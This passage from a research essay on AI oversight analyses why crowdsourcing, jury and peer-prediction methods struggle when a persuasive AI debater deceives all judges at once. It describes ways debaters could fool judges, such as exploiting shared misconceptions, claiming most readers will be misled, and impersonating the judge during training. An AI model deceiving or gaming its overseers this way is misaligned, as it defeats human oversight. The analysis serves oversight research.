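3. Use those rates to estimate everyone else's error rate and the covariance between each pair.
4. Check whether at least n/2 + 2 labelers have error rates below one half and covariances close to zero with everybody. Repeat with other groups of three and keep the solution that fits best.
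5. Take a weighted vote. One option is to count only the labelers who appear honest and give more weight to those with lower error rates.

In a large crowd, trying a random sample of the possible groups of three is enough. When most labelers are honest, a random group is all honest at least one time in eight, so 23 random groups have a 95% chance of including an all-honest one.

The two honest labelers beyond half ensure that the answer is unique. Any two groups of n/2 + 2 people overlap by at least four. If two explanations of the data both met the condition, at least four people would be honest in both. Three honest people are enough to determine everyone's error rate, so the explanations would be the same. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that exactly half the labelers being honest isn't enough, because two solutions with the honest and adversarial halves swapped can fit the data equally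 well.

This condition is demanding for a small panel. A panel of five can't tolerate any adversaries, and tolerating two requires a panel of eight, though a panel of 100 can tolerate 48. The five-labeler example above therefore falls outside the guarantee. The method worked there because D and E copied each other so crudely, but subtler colluders might have left more than one possible honest group.

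The method also needs many questions. If every measured rate of agreement is within β of its true value, and β is small enough, the estimated error rates are off by at most a constant times the fourth root of β. With ten labelers who all answer 1,000 questions, the standard bound puts β at about 0.064 with 95% confidence. Its fourth root is 0.50, so unless the constant is small, the guarantee barely limits the error in the estimates. Halving this bound would take 256 times as many questions. The bound is a worst case, so the estimates could be much more accurate in practice. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that their method clearly outperformed existing ones on simulated and real data with adversaries.

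Each labeler's answer can depend on the question and on a plan made beforehand, but not on the answers other labelers actually gave. An adversary who copied an honest labeler's answers would make mistakes correlated with that labeler's, and the covariance argument would no longer work.

### Discarding extreme estimates

Without collusion, the table of 2a − 1 for each pair of labelers is a rank-one matrix, meaning that each entry is one labeler's skill multiplied by the other's. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, treat an adversary's row and column as corrupted and try to recover the rest. Their method also works when the table has gaps because many pairs of labelers answered no questions in common. They note that Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee requires most labelers to have answered most questions.

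The method allows more than two possible answers. With M answers, skill becomes (M × accuracy − 1)/(M − 1), and the table uses the same adjustment for agreement. This works only if an honest labeler's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers.

Their algorithm has a parameter F, the largest number of adversaries that any labeler shares questions with. It runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess for everyone's skill.
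2. For each labeler, divide each entry in their row by the other person's guessed skill. Each result is an estimate of this labeler's own skill.
3. Throw out up to F estimates above the current guess and up to F below it. Average the rest to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.
5. Take a vote weighted by skill. Someone who does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so their vote counts against the answer they chose.

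(The algorithm ignores minus signs during the loop and works out afterwards who is worse than chance.)

In the five-labeler example, once the other guesses are right, A, B and C each imply that D's skill is 0.2. E implies that it is 5, and the algorithm throws out that value.

Ma and Olshevsky prove that this recovers the honest labelers' skills exactly when the network of shared questions is well enough connected. Roughly, for any two separate groups of labelers, at least one group must contain someone who shares questions with 2F + 1 or more people outside that group. A few adversaries can therefore do a lot of damage in a sparse network if they share questions with nearly everyone.

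If the experimenter assigns questions at random, the tolerable share of adversaries in a crowd of n labelers is about 1/(2 log log n), which shrinks slowly as the crowd grows. For ten billion people, it is still about 16%. That is much smaller than the share Kleindessner and Awasthi allow, but it applies when each labeler shares questions with only a tiny fraction of the others.

### Tests with added colluders

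Ma and Olshevsky tested their algorithm on 80 simulated workers and 1,600 two-answer questions. Twenty of the workers were adversaries, split into five groups of four. The members of each group gave identical answers and were right 30% of the time. Each adversary answered 40% of the questions, compared with about 4% for an honest worker, so the adversaries supplied over three-quarters of all the answers. The algorithm was usually wrong on less than 20% of the questions, while the existing methods they compared it with were wrong on more than 60%. It tolerated up to 28 adversaries out of 80.

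They also took 17 public datasets and replaced some of the real workers with colluders. Their algorithm made the fewest mistakes on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it could tolerate corruption of about half the crowd. Other methods did better on some datasets without added colluders. They don't list Kleindessner and Awasthi's method among those they compared.

Much of this success came from colluders who were wrong more often than right, because the algorithm could reverse their answers, as the Dawid–Skene method could in the 2014 simulation. The algorithm made no mistakes when the simulated adversaries were always wrong. Its error rate rose to about 35% as their accuracy approached 50%, then fell again as they became more accurate than chance.

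In another simulation, some of the colluders were right 70% of the time. The algorithm gave them positive weight and followed them, with an error rate of 30%. Even if an algorithm estimates every honest labeler's skill correctly, a large group of colluders who are usually right can still decide the final answers.

### When most labelers are dishonest

Two explanations fit the five-labeler table, and we could choose between them only by making an assumption about the majority. A few trusted labels can replace that assumption. One explanation is that D and E are perfect, but they are actually wrong on 40% of questions. Checking their answers to six random questions against trusted labels would therefore have a 95% chance of catching a mistake and ruling that explanation out.

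*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) builds on this idea with a method that works even if most labelers are dishonest. The method is meant to pick out the best items in a large collection, such as the top 10% of answers written by other workers. The person running the task, called the manager, personally rates a small number of items.

The manager's ratings are necessary when honest raters are in the minority, because dishonest raters could copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but shuffle which items get which ratings. The two groups would look equally consistent, and only someone who had looked at the items could tell which was right.

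The method has four steps:

1. Give each rater a random selection of items to rate from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate which items each rater would have put in the top share if they had rated everything. Two raters will rarely have seen the same items, so the algorithm looks for a few patterns of opinion that explain the ratings of the whole crowd.
3. After everyone else has finished, have the manager rate a small random selection.
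4. Score each rater's estimated list against the manager's ratings. Combine the best-scoring lists, using as many as there are thought to be honest raters, and choose the final items from the result.

This works because there can't be many large groups that disagree with one another. If 20% of raters are honest and agree on what is good, the crowd has room for at most five separate groups of that size. The manager only has to find out which group is right, and that takes far fewer ratings than checking the whole collection.

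The algorithm also requires every estimated list to be the same length. Otherwise, if only 10% of items were good and honest people recommended few items, a spammer who recommended half the collection would have too much influence.

Dishonest raters can collude, see all the earlier ratings and know exactly how honest raters behave. The manager rates last so that dishonest raters can't react to the manager's choices. Honest raters must make independent errors, but they can be harsher or more lenient than the manager as long as they rank items in roughly the same order as the manager does.

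Let α be the share of raters who are honest, β the share of items to select, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality. Leaving out constants, each rater must rate about

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

items, and the manager must rate about

log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the manager doesn't depend on the size of the crowd, but it can be large. If a quarter of the raters are honest, the manager wants the best half of the items, and the acceptable loss is 0.1, the formulas give 1.28 million ratings from each rater and about 880 from the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the figure for the manager is close to the minimum any method would need.

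This approach depends completely on the manager, because the theory defines an item's true quality as the average rating the manager would give it. The manager's random errors cancel out, but if the manager has a misconception, the algorithm will favor raters who share it. An expert who supplies the trusted labels for a panel of judges would have the same influence.

### Conditions side by side

| Method | Who may be adversarial | What must hold for the rest | Trusted labels |
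|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty (Jagabathula and colleagues) | Labelers who give every item the same answer | Their share of the crowd times their average accuracy is above one half, by more if the adversaries' answer is common | None |
| Hard penalty (Jagabathula and colleagues) | Anyone, including colluders who can see the honest labels | Most never make mistakes, and every item gets at least one correct honest label | None |
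| Covariances (Kleindessner and Awasthi) | Almost half the labelers, if they don't react to other people's answers | At least n/2 + 2 labelers have a fixed error rate below one half, and each question has two answers | None |
| Rank-one matrix (Ma and Olshevsky) | Anyone, as long as no labeler shares questions with more than F adversaries | Accuracies are fixed, mistakes are independent and fall evenly over the wrong answers, and the network of shared questions is well connected | None |
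| Manager's ratings (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Anyone, including a majority who collude and see earlier ratings | A known share make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager does | A random sample, rated by the manager after everyone else |

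## Why methods for bad labelers do not fit a bad argument

In a grid of labels with a row for each judge and a column for each question, a bad labeler's errors fall in one row. Crowdsourcing methods look for such rows by comparing them with the others, then remove them, give them less weight or reverse them. A persuasive debater writes the argument that every judge reads before answering a question, so when it deceives them, the errors run down that question's column. Removing rows doesn't correct those errors, and a replacement judge reads the same argument.

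All the judges may be honest in the ordinary sense of reporting what they believe. But Kleindessner and Awasthi define an honest labeler as one who also has the same error rate on every question. A judge who is usually right, but usually wrong when a debater has a good false argument, doesn't meet this definition. If every judge is like this, the honest-majority condition fails.

### More judges, same argument

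Suppose a debater is arguing for the wrong answer to a two-answer question, and each judge who reads the argument has the same chance of believing it. The judges decide separately, so their errors are independent once the argument is fixed. This is how often the majority gets the question wrong:

| Judges on the panel | Each is wrong with probability 0.4 | Each is wrong with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
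| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 15 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Below one half, extra judges help. Above one half, they make the wrong verdict more certain.

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) states that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real juries rarely meet both conditions. Voters who never speak to each other can still err together because they saw the same evidence. Looking only at cases with exactly the same evidence can restore independence, but if that evidence is misleading, most voters will be wrong. One of the entry's examples is a trial with lying witnesses who seem honest.

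Most panels face a mixture of ordinary questions and questions that the debater steers. If each judge is wrong on 10% of the ordinary questions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on 60% of the steered ones, then each judge is right 80% of the time overall.

| Judges on the panel | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy expected if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
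| 5 | 85.7% | 94.2% |
| 15 | 84.3% | 99.6% |
| 101 | 80.4% | almost 100% |

As the panel grows, it improves at first because the judges correct each other's ordinary mistakes. It then gets worse because the majority more reliably gets the steered questions wrong. A very large panel would get the unsteered four-fifths of the questions right and the steered fifth wrong. A later jury theorem in the encyclopedia's entry does guarantee steady improvement with size, even when evidence sometimes misleads. But it requires a voter's accuracy to be 60% at least as often as 40%, 70% at least as often as 30%, and so on. That condition fails here because accuracy is 40% on a fifth of the questions and never 60%.

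Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't expose the problem. Any two agree on 76% of questions. If their errors were independent, each judge would have a skill of √(2 × 0.76 − 1), or about 0.72, which means an accuracy of 86%. Independent errors at that accuracy would match every pair's agreement rate, so Kleindessner and Awasthi's method would accept all the judges as honest and overstate their accuracy by six points.

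The full vote counts contain a little more information. With 15 judges, a steered question typically splits the panel nine to six, while an ordinary one splits it about 13 to two or 14 to one. An evaluator could check the close votes, but a hard question on which each judge is wrong 40% of the time also splits the panel nine to six, with the majority correct. And if an argument persuades 90% of judges, the votes look just like those on an easy question.

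### A cap on the error rate of every question

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well algorithms can learn from examples, has a name for the condition that a panel needs here. In the simplest model of bad labels, every label is wrong with the same probability, which is a version of the fixed-error assumption. Massart noise, named after the mathematician Pascal Massart, is a weaker assumption. The probability that a label is wrong, written η(x), may differ for every item x, and an adversary may choose it, but it can't exceed a cap below one half:

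η(x) ≤ η < 1/2

This allows a lot of interference. If the cap is 40%, a panel of about 65 judges gets even the worst question right 95% of the time. If the cap is 49%, the same reliability takes about 6,800 judges, so the condition is of little practical use when the cap is near one half.

For a debate, the cap means that on every question, fewer than half of the potential judges would believe the wrong answer, whatever the debater writes. Whether this is true depends on the debater as much as on the judges, so more persuasive debaters could make it false.

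Average error rates can't establish that every claim is under the cap. In the Covid study by Rahman and colleagues, judges accepted 63% of the wrong answers that a lone consultant defended, so some claims must have been over the cap. In debates, 29.9% of final verdicts were wrong. If every claim misled 30% of judges, a panel of 15 would be right 95% of the time. If a third of the claims misled 90% of judges and the rest misled nobody, the average would also be 30%, but the panel would be right only 67% of the time.

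Even when questions over the cap are rare, a debater may be able to bring them up often. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers debates that break a large claim into smaller questions for people to answer. Suppose people are systematically wrong on at most 1% of the questions they normally see. Debaters choose which questions come up, and after training they might ask strange questions that mostly fall within that 1%.

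The post suggests requiring arguments to hold up despite such errors. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to a limited share of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim holds up no matter which answers Bob overwrites. Measuring that share requires an agreed distribution of questions, and the post leaves open which one to use. A reader objected that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, in which case Bob could overwrite every answer Alice needs.

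### A separate debate for each judge

If one transcript can mislead a whole panel, the evaluator could run a new debate for each judge. The dishonest debater would then have to succeed several times, and a lucky phrase in one debate would change only one vote.

Whether separate debates help depends on how often the debater wins on that question. Suppose it wins 40% of the time and each transcript persuades either every judge or none. A panel that shares one transcript is wrong 40% of the time, while five judges with separate debates reach a wrong majority 32% of the time. If the debater wins 60% of the time, separate debates raise the error rate from 60% to 68%. Running more debates reduces the effect of luck in any single transcript, but the same policy writes every transcript, using the same skills and tricks.

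Training makes this a serious problem, because it rewards a policy for whatever works repeatedly. Kenton and colleagues trained a model without an opponent, and it impersonated the judge or critic in almost all of its solutions. If each judge had been given a different solution from that model, almost every judge would still have seen the same kind of trick.

Two debaters that start from the same base model and train against the same judge could easily find the same weakness, even if training them separately gives them less in common. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, measurements of the starting model and the judge were enough to predict which flaw training would exploit first.

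### Juries with different weaknesses

Varying the judges might also help. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. An argument that exploits one judge's bias may not persuade a judge without that bias.

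Mixing different types of judges could greatly reduce errors. Suppose an argument fools 80% of one type of judge and 20% of two other types. A panel of 15 judges of the vulnerable type would reach the wrong verdict more than 99% of the time, while a panel with five of each type would do so 16% of the time. The debater could respond by putting three tricks into one argument, one for each type of judge, but it would have to find all three and combine them without making the argument less convincing.

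According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error if most of the judges share the bias behind it, however many judges there are. So it matters how different the available judges are.

AI judges tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the correlation between errors within single-model juries was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging 15 votes reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.4 independent votes would. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

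*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries from five small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Using judges with different designs doesn't necessarily help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been 50.3%. Some of this overlap may come from the models reading the rating scale differently from the human raters, in which case calling those answers "wrong" is too strong. But nobody was trying to fool these judges,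 and a debater looking for an argument that would fool all of them would already have many shared mistakes to exploit.

### Panels that read a debate

Carro and colleagues tested juries in debates. For human juries, they used individual judges' answers to calculate how groups of them would have voted. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

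These gains come mostly from reading the debate, since they compare the same groups' votes before and after it. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so an equal vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. Three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would have reached 66.7% by simple majority. Discussing the question in a group did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

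Each AI panel combined judges told to hold true beliefs with judges told to hold false ones, and one side had one more judge than the other, so accuracy started near 50%. All the judges on a uniform panel were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. After a debate, the accuracy of a three-judge vote rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, and the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, and panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three.

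Making the judges discuss the question until they agreed cut the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because the accuracy of panels with a well-informed majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

When judges could discuss the question without having to agree, those in the minority often changed their minds, and on uniform panels the correct ones gave way more often:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched to the wrong answer | Wrong minority judges who switched to the correct answer |
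|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 judges, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between uniform and diverse panels was clear with seven judges (p < 0.001) but could be chance with three (p = 0.21). Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

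This is encouraging for diversity, but it doesn't yet test the jury argument. The diverse judges had different demographic personas as well as different underlying models, so either could have made the difference. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting on diverse panels, the arrangement that would best keep one judge's weakness from spreading to the others. Their debaters also defended assigned statements without looking for the claims or arguments most likely to fool a particular jury. Carro and colleagues say their results concern average cases, while Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda, still lists pooling human judgments and weighting them by confidence as open questions.

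*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, recommends a minority veto when the AI judges on a jury approve nearly everything. The evaluator treats an answer as suspect if even a few judges object to it. AICET found this much more robust than majority voting. If five judges each have an independent 60% chance of accepting a wrong answer, all five accept it only 8% of the time.

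But if each judge also rejects 10% of correct answers, 41% of correct answers will face an objection from at least one of the five. An opposing critic can exploit a veto too, because under the strictest version of this rule it only has to persuade one judge.

### Judges who never read the debate

The crowdsourcing methods need some honest labelers, and a debater can't influence people who never see its arguments. An evaluator could therefore ask some judges to answer without seeing the debate and use them as the honest labelers.

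Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, provide a method that seems suited to this. It allows adversaries to be in the majority, as long as the evaluator can name one trusted labeler. It works in four stages:

1. Calculate how often each pair of labelers agrees.
2. Separate the labelers into two groups by looking for those whose agreement rates fit the Dawid–Skene model.
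3. Treat the group containing the trusted labeler as honest.
4. Combine the other group's answers into one label per question, and count it as a single extra labeler alongside the honest ones.

The method needs more than K² honest labelers who do better than chance, where K is the number of possible answers to each question. That means at least five honest labelers for two answers and 17 for four. The adversaries may see the questions and coordinate in any way, but they must not see the honest labels. A debater meets this last condition if it writes its arguments before the unexposed judges answer.

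The method looks for judges whose answers move together, but good arguments also move judges together. Suppose unexposed judges are right on 70% of questions, with independent errors, and a debate changes the exposed judges' answers on 30 questions out of 100. The exposed judges' accuracy rises to 79% if the debate convinces them all of the right answer on those 30, and falls to 49% if it convinces them all of the wrong one. In both cases their answers are too similar to fit independent errors, so with enough questions the method would put them in the adversarial group and reduce their answers to one vote. The method could therefore treat judges as adversaries even when a critic had helped them reject wrong answers, as a critic did in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

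An evaluator could also check how often the exposed judges agree with the unexposed ones. That would work in this example, because the corrected judges agree with an unexposed judge on 62% of questions and the deceived ones on only 50%.

But it works only because the unexposed judges are also right 70% of the time on the 30 questions that the debate affected. Suppose instead that those 30 questions involve a common misconception, so that unexposed judges are right on only 20% of them and on 80% of the rest. A debate can either correct the misconception or reinforce it.

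| Unexposed judges | What the debate does on 30 questions | Accuracy of exposed judges | Agreement with an unexposed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 70% accurate throughout | Corrects everyone | 79% | 62% |
| Independent errors, 70% accurate throughout | Deceives everyone | 49% | 50% |
| Share a misconception about the 30 questions | Corrects everyone | 86% | 54% |
| Share a misconception about the 30 questions | Deceives everyone | 56% | 72% |

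In the case of the misconception, the deceived judges look much better than the corrected ones. The check would therefore pass a debater that exploits what people already believe and could fail one that teaches them something new.

Unexposed judges may not even beat chance. Carro and colleagues' participants did no better than chance before they read a debate, though the experiment deliberately included people with false beliefs. Researchers use debate for questions that people can't answer well unaided, so there is less need for a debate where unexposed judges are good enough to serve as the honest group.

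### Where the labeler methods do work

The crowdsourcing methods can still help with AI oversight, because some failures do belong to particular judges. For example, an attacker might tamper with one model on a panel, or a judge might collude with a debater built from the same model. *RoPoLL* treats problems such as refusing to answer for safety reasons, or flattering the system under evaluation, as corruption of individual judges. It shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a plain average by any amount, and replaces the average with a robust estimate that tolerates corruption of up to half the jury. This is a good defence as long as most of the jury is free of the fault.

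The methods can also handle a debater whose tricks work on only a few judges, such as hidden text that one company's models mistake for instructions. Suppose 15 judges are each right on 90% of ordinary questions, and the debater steers a fifth of all questions. On those, four judges fall to 40% accuracy and the other eleven are unaffected. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method needs ten honest labelers on a panel of 15, and this panel has eleven. With enough questions, the method would correctly estimate overall accuracy at 90% for the eleven and 80% for the four, and detect that the four make correlated errors.

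If the trick fools a few different judges each time, no judge has a fixed error rate, so the method's assumptions fail. A simple majority vote can still work, since most judges are unaffected on any given question.

But the votes alone don't show how many judges are susceptible to the debater. Suppose eleven of the 15 are susceptible and only four resist. The eleven agree with one another as often as independent judges with an accuracy of 86% would, and there are enough of them that the method would take them for the honest group. It would then estimate the accuracy of the four resistant judges at 83% instead of the true 90%. Because those four agree with each other more often than independent judges with 83% accuracy would, the method would identify them as the colluders.

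## What incentives for strategic labelers can and cannot do

Crowdsourcing platforms pay people for labels, and some people report whatever earns them the most. Suppose an evaluator pays judges for agreeing with the rest of their panel. A strategic judge who concludes from a debate that A is right will still vote for B if they expect most of the panel to choose B. A deceived judge votes for B because the debate convinced them that B is right. The two votes look identical, but a better payment scheme could change only the strategic judge's vote.

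The same distinction applies to AI judges. If training rewards a model for matching other judges, the model has an incentive to report the verdict it expects from them, even when its own assessment of the debate differs.

### Paying for predictions instead of agreement

Peer prediction methods pay each labeler according to how their report relates to other people's reports, so they can be used when nobody knows the right answers. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the idea for settings such as product reviews, but its numerical example applies equally well to two judges, Carol and Dan.

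Suppose Carol and Dan judge the same answers, half of which are correct. Each accepts 85% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. When Carol decides that an answer is wrong, there is still a 54% chance that Dan will accept it, because Carol may be mistaken and because Dan accepts nearly half of wrong answers. If the evaluator paid Carol for matching Dan, she would do better to lie and accept the answer.

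The peer-prediction method removes this temptation:

1. Carol and Dan report their verdicts separately.
2. The evaluator uses the known error rates to turn Carol's report into a prediction about Dan. If Carol rejects the answer, the prediction is that Dan accepts it with a probability of 54%. If Carol accepts it, the prediction is 71%.
3. Carol's payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to Dan's actual verdict.

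| Carol's report | Payment if Dan accepts | Payment if Dan rejects | Average payment when Carol thinks the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Accept (dishonest) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Honest reporting now earns the labeler more than dishonest reporting. Adding the same amount to every payment makes all the payments positive without changing which report is best. Miller and colleagues also show that multiplying the payments by a large enough number makes the gain from honest reporting outweigh a bribe of any given size, or the effort of checking the answer properly.

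But the evaluator needs the judges' error rates to make the prediction, and a persuasive debater can change those rates. Suppose better arguments raise the share of wrong answers that Carol and Dan accept from 45% to 75%. Carol knows this, but the evaluator still uses the old figure. When Carol thinks an answer is wrong, there is now a 79% chance that Dan will accept it. She earns −0.65 on average if she honestly rejects the answer and −0.53 if she lies and accepts it, so the payments encourage her to lie. Miller and colleagues suggest letting judges report this kind of private information too, but that helps only if they know how persuasive the debater has become.

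### When everyone gives the same answer

Carol and Dan could also stop reading the debates and accept everything. Each would then earn −0.34 every time, which is more than the average of −0.63 for honest work. Neither could do better by changing only their own report, so this is also an equilibrium.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this problem for questions with two possible answers by using several questions at once. In the simplest version, Carol earns a point if she agrees with Dan on a question they both judged, and loses a point if her verdict on a second question matches his verdict on a third. Agreement between verdicts on different questions can only come from Carol and Dan's general habits, so subtracting it leaves the agreement that comes from the question itself.

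If both labelers accept every answer, each always gains a point for agreeing on the shared question and loses one for matching on unrelated questions, which leaves them with zero. If both are right 80% of the time and half of the answers are correct, they agree on 68% of shared questions and would match on 50% of unrelated ones, so each earns an average of 0.18 points per question. Judging carefully and reporting honestly is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher average score. The evaluator doesn't need to know anyone's error rates.

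Two judges who both reverse every verdict also earn 0.18. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small chance of being paired with a trusted judge, who reports truthfully and does better than guessing, essentially removes every equilibrium except the honest one. They also assume that judges don't know whose reports will determine their payment, so that they can't collude.

### Paying a crowd that includes saboteurs

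Adversarial labelers can damage the incentives as well as the labels, because an honest labeler's payment may depend on an adversarial labeler's report. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) presents payments designed for a crowd in which some people want money and others collude to cause trouble.

They pay labelers based on a form of mutual information, which measures how far two sets of reports depart from what unrelated labelers would produce. For the two judges who are right 80% of the time, this measure is again 0.18.

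The simplest scheme compares each labeler with one other person chosen at random. It guarantees that honest labeling earns within a certain margin of the best possible strategy, but this margin is at least about four times the share of adversaries. If 10% of the crowd is adversarial, the margin is about 0.4, which is more than twice what those two judges would earn for honest work, so the guarantee is of little use to them.

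A more elaborate scheme uses the Dawid–Skene model. It divides the labelers into three groups, estimates error rates from one group, uses those rates to infer answers from another group's labels, and pays the remaining group according to how well their reports track the inferred answers. The groups then swap roles. With enough labelers and questions, the margin shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes that all non-adversarial labelers have the same confusion matrix, and it relies on a learning theorem that allows at most one labeler in 2,700 to be adversarial. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm would raise this limit.

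Even a much higher limit would not cover the case of a persuasive debater, because these payments, like the crowdsourcing methods, work only when some labelers form their impressions without the adversary's influence.

### Why payment doesn't undeceive a judge

A deceived judge already reports honestly, so the payments have no dishonesty to correct. They may even penalise judges who aren't deceived.

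In an example using Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, yes and no are each the right answer to half of the questions. A debater steers judges to the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, half of them towards yes and half towards no, and every judge always believes the transcript. Any two judges agree on all shared questions, and their verdicts on unrelated questions would match half the time. Each judge therefore earns 0.5 points per question, the most anyone can earn when the two verdicts are equally common.

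Suppose another judge joins who sees through every false argument and is always right. This judge agrees with the others on only 80% of questions and earns 0.3 points. Voting for whatever the others will believe would raise that to 0.5, so the payments give the only accurate judge a reason to report wrong answers.

The scheme was designed to withhold rewards from judges who say yes to everything. But a debater's transcripts persuade judges to answer yes on some questions and no on others, so their agreement varies across questions just as it would if they had all recognised the truth. If most judges rejected the false arguments, the payments would favour those judges instead of the misled ones, but a majority vote would already have been right.

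Payment could still help when a debater succeeds because judges are careless. A judge with more at stake might check a quotation or work through a step in the argument. But peer prediction rewards this effort only if the other judges make it too. A judge who spends an hour finding a flaw that everyone else has missed will usually earn less for reporting it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a rule that can find the right answer without trusted labels, even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than was predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, although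 the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Many of those who know the right answer also expect a lot of yes answers, because they realise the mistake is common. The average prediction for yes is therefore higher than the actual share, so the rule chooses no.

Suppose 60% of the judges in a debate choose B, but the judges predict, on average, that 75% will. A gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule selects A.

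This is the best available answer to the argument that errors can't be corrected when the same transcript has deceived the judges. Unlike voting, it uses the minority's knowledge that the argument for B is misleading and will fool many people.

An example with assumed numbers shows why it works. Suppose the case for B persuades 90% of judges when B is right and 60% when B is wrong, and B is right in four out of seven debates. The judges know all of this, but not whether B is right this time. A judge who was persuaded gives B a two-thirds probability of being right, and so predicts that 80% of judges will vote for B. A judge who wasn't persuaded gives B a one-quarter probability and predicts 67.5%.

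| | Judges who choose B | Average prediction for B | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is wrong | 60% | 75% | A |
| B is right | 90% | 78.75% | B |

Every prediction is a weighted average of 60% and 90%, so it falls between them. The actual vote is always one of those two figures, so it is 90% if it is above the predictions and 60% if it is below them.

The judges therefore need to know how often the debater's arguments persuade people when it is right and when it is wrong, which are the judges' own TPR and FPR for this debater. The evaluator no longer needs to know these rates, but the judges have to update their estimates as the debater improves.

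A more persuasive debater could defeat the rule by improving faster than the judges realise. If its false arguments now persuade 80% of judges, but judges still predict from the old rates, their average prediction for B is only 77.5%. B is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it, even though it is wrong. With these numbers, the rule fails once false arguments persuade more than about 77% of judges.

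An easier attack would be for the debater to tell the judges that B is correct but counterintuitive, and that most readers will fall for the other side's argument. If this brings the average prediction for B below 60%, B wins without any extra votes. An honest opponent could respond by warning that most people fall for B, which would push predictions back up. The debate would then be partly about what other judges will think, and the honest side has no obvious advantage there. These attacks are hypothetical, but they require only ordinary persuasion about a new subject.

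The rule also depends on the minority knowing more about the correct answer. In Liu and colleagues' study, some judges spotted the manipulative rhetoric but were no better at naming the culprit. Judges like these might predict very well how others would be misled without having a better answer themselves.

The rule also has two technical limits. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that it assumes people report their votes and predictions honestly. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) reports that the original proof covers only two possible truths and some special cases, and that a general version came later. The first limit is easier to address, because a payment scheme based on the same idea already existed. The scheme in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, which gives even people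 who expect to be in the minority a reason to answer honestly. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer each question.

### Paying the models that write the answers

An evaluator could reward models by peer prediction instead of rewarding a debater for winning a judge's verdict. No judge would then decide whether an answer is right.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested this on language models that answer questions. Several models, called participants, each write an answer. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a different participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as the hint receives

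log Pr(other answer | hint) − log Pr(other answer)

A hint's author scores 0.69 if the hint raises the expert's probability from 10% to 20%, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 5%. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict poorly informed ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The expert can be a very weak model because it never has to decide who is right.

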